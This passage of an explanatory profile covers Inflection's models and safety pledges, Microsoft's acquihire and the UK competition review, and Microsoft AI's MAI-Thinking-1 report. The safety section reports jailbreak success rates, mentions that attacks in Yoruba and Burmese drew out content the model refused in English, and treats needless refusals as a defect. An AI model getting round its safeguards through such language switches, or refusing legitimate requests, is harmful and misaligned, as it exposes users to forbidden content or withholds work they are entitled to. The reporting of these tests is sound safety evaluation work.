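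**Inflection-2** followed on 22 November 2023. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023) gives the model's training compute as about 10²⁵ operations on 5,000 H100s, roughly 17 times Chinchilla's. The model was several times larger than Inflection-1 but cheaper and faster to run, because the company had moved to newer chips and improved its software.

Inflection called Inflection-2 the second most capable language model in the world, after GPT-4. The claim depended mostly on a narrow lead over PaLM 2 Large, which had used a similar amount of compute. Synthedia's *Inflection AI Announces Inflection-2 LLM with Significantly Improved Performance* described the same results as a rough tie, with each model slightly ahead on some tests. Inflection also left blanks in its tables where a rival's developers had not published a score. Synthedia found this odd for Meta's Llama 2, which anyone could download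 and test.

**Inflection-2.5**, announced on 7 March 2024, was the last of the three. The company reported that the model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. For Inflection-1, the corresponding figures were 72% and 4%.

The compute half of that claim relies on a figure OpenAI had not disclosed, GPT-4's training compute. The software developer Simon Willison remarked on his blog that he hadn't known the number was public (Willison (2024), in *8th March 2024*). Nine months earlier, Inflection itself had been guessing which compute class GPT-4 belonged to. The 94% is an average of test scores, so it depends a good deal on the choice of tests. Based on the figures in the table above, Inflection-1's score was 84% of GPT-4's on MMLU but only 53% on HumanEval.

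Inflection closely checked one of its tests, MT-Bench, a popular set of questions for comparing chatbots. It found that nearly a quarter of the reasoning, mathematics and coding questions had wrong reference answers or flawed premises, and it published a corrected version.

### Safety commitments

On 21 July 2023, Inflection made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House, along with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments, with no deadlines or penalties. The companies promised, for example, to have independent experts help test their systems before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly what their systems could and could not do.

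Suleyman represented Inflection at the event, according to *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023). The same day, Inflection AI published *The precautionary principle* (2023), in which it wrote that an AI might surpass people at every cognitive task within a decade unless there were real guardrails and technical advances. The company called for a legal ban on using chatbots in electioneering. It also said safety was the reason it was founded, although Hoffman had described its original mission as building a tool that understands its user.

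Inflection AI published a fuller policy, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety*, on 30 October 2023, when the UK government was collecting such documents from AI companies for its AI Safety Summit. The company promised to increase the size of its models in steps and check their safety at each step. A safety team independent of the product and technical teams could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Mental health professionals had helped test how Pi handled sensitive conversations, and other outside experts were looking at whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. The company was also running a small pilot scheme that paid security researchers to find weaknesses.

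The policy was fairly specific about how Inflection tested and monitored its products, but it named no level of dangerous ability at which the company would pause training. Inflection could not launch a model that failed its internal standards. Some of the policy was still a plan. In June the company had promised a separate memo on Pi's safety, and in October a technical safety paper was still its "next milestone". Inflection expected people to keep an AI companion for years or even decades, but it was only then building a team to study the psychological risks.

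At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, after Simonyan had left, Inflection signed further commitments that required it to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes Inflection among the signatories that had not yet published one.

The White House list, Inflection's statement about it and the October policy do not name Simonyan. The policy gives the chief executive a role in reviewing training data but does not mention the chief scientist. Simonyan presumably knew about and accepted these commitments, since they governed the models he was responsible for, but the company made them and Suleyman presented them in public.

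### The deal with Microsoft

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees. Suleyman told Bass that Inflection had not found an effective business model. The company had been talking to investors about raising more money. Microsoft later argued that subscriptions to a chatbot with so few users could not have paid for new models.

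The two companies had agreed a letter of intent by 1 March, six days before the launch of Inflection-2.5. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) described the deal in five parts:

- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
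- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection.
- It lent some of the departing staff back to Inflection for a time as technical support.

The CMA removed the sums from its published decision. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that Microsoft had paid $650 million to license the technology, and that Inflection used the money to repay its investors. That amount was less than half of what they had invested, so it alone could not have repaid them in full.

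Hoffman had a connection to both sides, as a co-founder and board member of Inflection who also sat on Microsoft's board.

### Was it an acquisition?

Microsoft hired nearly all of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology without buying the company. Merger rules usually apply to purchases of businesses, so such a deal could let a large company absorb a competitor without review. In July 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened a formal inquiry to decide whether the deal was a merger and, if so, whether it harmed competition.

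Under UK law, a merger happens when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control, and an enterprise can be just part of a business's activities. Buying "bare assets", such as equipment or the services of individual workers, does not count. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately on the open market, and whether the extra value came from the people having already worked together at Inflection.

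Microsoft argued that it had only recruited staff in a free labour market. Each person had decided individually whether to accept, no offer depended on how many others said yes, and some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. It said the licence was meant to protect the recruits from lawsuits over using what they knew. Inflection still owned Pi, its users' data and all its intellectual property. Microsoft also said it had no use for a second chatbot alongside its own Copilot, and that it had not continued Inflection's business, which combined a consumer product with sales to companies.

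The CMA disagreed, reasoning that AI technology goes out of date so quickly that the team able to keep developing it is the core of the business. It found that taking over that team and its shared know-how was enough to count as acquiring an enterprise, and that the licence strengthened the case. The staff's individual contracts didn't change this, because Microsoft had made offers to every employee and the waiver of legal claims was a condition of those offers. Nor did Microsoft need to continue the whole business, since the former Inflection team was carrying on its consumer work at Microsoft.

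This seems the better reading, particularly because the arrangement to lend staff back shows that Inflection needed its former employees' help after they had left. Microsoft's strongest point is that Pi and its users stayed with Inflection. "An acquisition in all but form" is therefore a fair description of what happened to Simonyan's research team, but less so of what happened to the product.

The CMA also had to show that the deal was large enough to review. Inflection's UK turnover was too small, so the regulator used the alternative test, a combined share of at least 25% of some service in the UK. In February 2024, Microsoft and Inflection together had 60–70% of web visits to a selection of chatbots. Nearly all of those visits were to ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Copilot and Pi had at most 5% each, so without ChatGPT the combined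 share of visits would have been well below 25%.

Pi's small share also explains why the Competition and Markets Authority cleared the deal on 4 September 2024. Pi ranked tenth of the 14 chatbots and was not gaining ground. Its general abilities were broadly comparable to those of many competitors. Those competitors did not see its emotional intelligence as a serious threat and could have copied its features if users had come to value them. None of the business customers that had considered Inflection's models found them more attractive than established alternatives.

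The decision mattered more as a precedent. Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024) called it the first published ruling by a competition authority on an "acquihire", a deal made mainly to obtain a company's staff. Ronan Scanlan, a competition lawyer quoted by Steptoe (2024), objected that a vast number of companies might now have to ask whether their hiring counted as a merger.

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, and turned to selling its technology to businesses. It kept its chatbot, Pi, running despite early reports that it was giving up on it, and in August 2024 limited how many messages free users could send. According to a recent Inflection job advertisement, the company still runs Pi and offers language models to companies that want their own products to have a similar manner.

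## Chief scientist at Microsoft AI, from March 2024

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told staff about the new hires on 19 March 2024. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, he wrote that Suleyman and Simonyan would form an organisation called Microsoft AI to work on Copilot, the company's AI assistant, and its other consumer AI products and research. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, reporting to Nadella, and Simonyan became chief scientist, reporting to Suleyman. The teams behind Copilot, the Bing search engine and the Edge browser moved into the new organisation.

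Simonyan's role was limited to Microsoft AI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, kept responsibility for AI strategy across the company, and OpenAI remained Microsoft's most important AI partner. Nadella wrote that Simonyan had "led the development of some of the biggest AI breakthroughs" of the past decade, including AlphaZero. That overstates his role in AlphaZero, since he appears far down the author list.

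### The limits in the OpenAI agreement

Simonyan specialised in training large models, but at first Microsoft could not build the largest ones. Its agreement with OpenAI barred it from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks. The agreement also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (2025). A developer at such a cap can make a model bigger only by training it on less text. Suleyman called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

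Microsoft partly got around the problem through distillation, training its own models on the outputs of OpenAI's so that they did nearly as well at certain tasks. The Information reported that a later reshuffle of Suleyman's managers suggested this approach might have reached its limits. In August 2025, Microsoft AI released an in-house language model, MAI-1-preview, presumably trained within the cap.

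Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated their agreement in October 2025. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft was now free to pursue superintelligence itself while still working closely with OpenAI. According to *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main* (Dellinger, 2026), the companies changed the terms again in April 2026, leaving Microsoft freer to look for other partners.

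### The Superintelligence Team

On 6 November 2025 Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Simonyan as chief scientist. Simonyan and other senior researchers in the division would shift their focus to the new team, according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025). The team also included people Microsoft had hired from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman would not say how many chips the team had.

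Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) proposed "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that always works in the service of people. He rejected a race to AGI. In an interview with Albergotti (2025) for *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, he called accelerating at all costs "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti reported that Microsoft's superintelligence team would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

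Suleyman also told Goldman and Kahn that the United States should accelerate AI development, and that companies should move as fast as they could without causing harm. Moving fast and avoiding harm are compatible only if developers can tell in time when a system is becoming unsafe, which is hard to do. Goldman and Kahn thought that "superintelligence" was, for the moment, more a marketing term than a scientific one.

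### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI announced seven models on 2 June 2026, for images, speech, transcription, code and reasoning. MAI-Thinking-1 was its first reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, is by "The Microsoft AI Team". Its title page names no individuals, and its table of contents lists no contributors section like the Gopher paper's. Some of the methods below resemble Simonyan's earlier research, but they are common in the industry and don't show what he did on this model.

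The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 35 billion of them for each token, so it costs much less to run than an ordinary network of the same size. This design is called a mixture of experts. Every second layer contains 512 small networks, the experts, and a router scores them for each token and sends the token to eight of them. Simonyan had worked on scaling such models at DeepMind.

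Microsoft AI tested each design change on a series of models of increasing size, because ideas that help a small model often help a large one less. For the existing design, the team fitted a curve relating the loss L to the training compute C:

L = A × C^(−α) + E

A and α are constants, and E is again the error that no model can remove. The team used the curve to estimate how much compute the existing design would need to match a new one. The new design's efficiency gain is that amount divided by the compute it had used. One variant, for example, put experts in every layer and kept one expert always active. Its gain was 1.03 when the team counted arithmetic operations, a slight improvement. When the team counted training time, the gain was 0.82, so the existing design would have reached the same quality in 82% of the time, and the team kept it.

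The team trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, then on another 3.55 trillion that emphasised science, mathematics and code. That is about 970 tokens for each active parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. Applied to active parameters only, the approximate formula used earlier for Chinchilla gives about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 12 times Chinchilla's total. Inflection had reported a little more, about 10²⁵, for Inflection-2 in 2023. MAI-Thinking-1's abilities must therefore owe a good deal to things other than the scale of this first stage, such as its data, design and the reinforcement learning that followed.

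#### Training without distillation

Microsoft AI did not train the model on the outputs of other companies' models, and it tried to remove AI-written text from the data for the first stage of training. *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* argues that a model trained to imitate another is tied to that model's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. There is also a commercial reason, since Microsoft can tell business customers where the training data came from.

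The launch keynote, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), went further and claimed "zero distillation". That is true only of distillation from other companies' models, because the team repeatedly distilled its own. The team also used language models to write some of the later training tasks and grade some of the answers, and it used OpenAI's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens.

#### Reinforcement learning

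The model had seen no worked examples of reasoning by an AI, so it had to learn to reason by trial and error. For each problem, the team sampled 128 answers and gave each a reward, Rᵢ. It then calculated how far each answer stood above or below the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if Aᵢ is positive and less likely if Aᵢ is negative. Suppose 32 of the 128 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an Aᵢ of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 128 were right, none would score above the mean, and the model would learn nothing from them. The team therefore kept only problems that the model solved between 10% and 80% of the time.

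Long runs of this kind are unstable because the model can become too predictable to try new approaches, or so random that training collapses. The team kept the randomness near a target by adjusting how far each update could raise the probability of a token. When a run still collapsed, the team trained an earlier version of the model on about a million pieces of reasoning saved from the run and continued from there.

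The team trained three specialist models this way. One covered science, mathematics and competitive programming, another covered software work and tool use, and the third covered helpfulness and safety. The team then trained a single model on the outputs of all three and finished it with a short further round of reinforcement learning.

#### Scores

Microsoft AI took its rivals' percentage scores from the rivals' own publications. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes GPT-5.4. Both companies have since released stronger models.

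| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

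In its announcement, the company described the model as "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. That is accurate, but the model did worse against Opus on the other two software tests, trailing by seven points on SWE-Bench Verified and 19 on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI's much smaller coding model, with 5 billion parameters, scored 51% on SWE-Bench Pro, so that test may not separate models very well. The technical report acknowledges that MAI-Thinking-1 does not lead the field.

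The company also hired people to compare answers to 1,276 tasks without knowing which model had written them. They preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 49% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 45%. In the comparison with Opus 4.6, they preferred MAI-Thinking-1 in 43% of cases and Opus in 52%. MAI-Thinking-1's lead over Sonnet came from style and conciseness, and the raters found no clear difference in factual accuracy.

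#### Safety and helpfulness

Microsoft AI considered it a defect to help with a request that its policy forbids or to refuse one that it allows. Some training prompts called for a full or partial refusal, while others touched on a sensitive subject but called for a proper answer. AI judges scored each response on its tone, whether it followed the policy, and whether it engaged with the request as much as it should.

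An answer that breaks the policy gets the lowest possible reward, however good it is in other ways, and quality counts only for answers that comply. The team chose this rule over the simpler option of averaging compliance scores with a general quality score because the model that scored quality often rated unsafe answers highly. In one check, it gave three or more out of five to 87.8% of the answers that broke the policy.

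In the company's own tests, MAI-Thinking-1 balanced safety and helpfulness better than Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight subject areas. Attempts to trick it into breaking the rules worked 4.4% of the time with simple techniques and 26.8% with techniques that adapted to its replies. The figures for Opus 4.6 were similar, at 3.0% and 25.1%, though they included the effect of Anthropic's safety filters. In Yoruba, Burmese and several other languages, testers also got MAI-Thinking-1 to produce content that it reliably refused to produce in English, though further training closed much of that gap.

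The company did not run structured tests of dangerous capabilities for this release, such as tests of how much the model could help someone build a weapon. Outside experts had been examining a version of that question at Inflection in 2023. Microsoft AI's own testers also did not test the model's use of tools, although that was one of its main purposes.

The company presented the model as a step towards humanist superintelligence. It argued that AI must stay under human control and that a model that refuses legitimate requests is not truly serving people. The second point is a reasonable argument against needless refusals. But these tests mainly measure what a model will tell its users, so they do little to show whether a much more capable system would stay under control.

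Microsoft opened MAI-Thinking-1 to the public as a preview in August 2026.

### Changes in 2026

In March 2026 Microsoft put other executives in charge of Copilot. In Microsoft's *Announcing Copilot leadership update*, Nadella presented Suleyman as the right person to advance the company's models. GeekWire reported that Suleyman told staff he could now commit fully to superintelligence and would deliver new models over the next five years. His work now overlapped more with Simonyan's.

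Ali Farhadi joined Microsoft at about the same time. He is a professor at the University of Washington and had been chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Microsoft also recruited other researchers from the institute. The Decoder linked the departures partly to the institute's main funder, which preferred to fund practical applications rather than expensive frontier models.

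In a profile published on 27 August 2026, GeekWire called Farhadi the head of the Superintelligence team, the role Suleyman had taken when the team launched. Farhadi's priorities were reliable, cheaper models, including specialised ones such as a healthcare model developed with the Mayo Clinic. Asked about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." His answer suggests that the team's everyday work is more conventional than its name implies.

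Early that September, Microsoft moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in Microsoft Research, into Microsoft AI. John Langford, one of the group's founders, resigned. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) wrote that the division's "ex-Inflection leadership" believed in scaling and was "aggressively not research". He accepted that bigger models are better and that the returns to scale are more predictable, but argued that new methods can pay off too, citing experiments in which a new design seemed to match a model of twice its size. Microsoft Research responded that AI Frontiers would continue its work under the new structure, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026).

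Langford was describing a reorganisation in which he had lost his group, and he did not name Simonyan. The technical report partly supports him, since the team favoured simple recipes that it could scale up. But the team also compared new layouts and modified its reinforcement learning algorithm. Calling the work "not research" is fair only if research means looking for fundamentally new methods, as Langford's group did.

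### Simonyan's current position and his views on safety

Fortune and Axios both named Simonyan as chief scientist on 6 November 2025, the last dated confirmation of his post. Windows Report's *Mustafa Suleyman Now Works Closely with Top AI Hires* also gives him that title in an undated list of Suleyman's leadership team. There seems to have been no news of his leaving by December 2026. GeekWire's August article did not mention him, but it was a profile of Farhadi, and a team can have both a head and a chief scientist. Langford's remark suggests that people from Inflection were still running the division in the autumn, though he may have meant only Suleyman.

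Simonyan's views on AI safety are much harder to establish than Suleyman's. Goldman and Kahn quoted Suleyman at length on risk, regulation and the pace of development, but mentioned Simonyan only to give his new post and explain how he had come to Microsoft. In his announcement, Nadella praised Simonyan's research but did not describe his opinions. Simonyan has worked with Suleyman since 2022 and may well share his view of humanist superintelligence, but accepting a senior post on the project does not show that he agrees with everything Suleyman has said about it.
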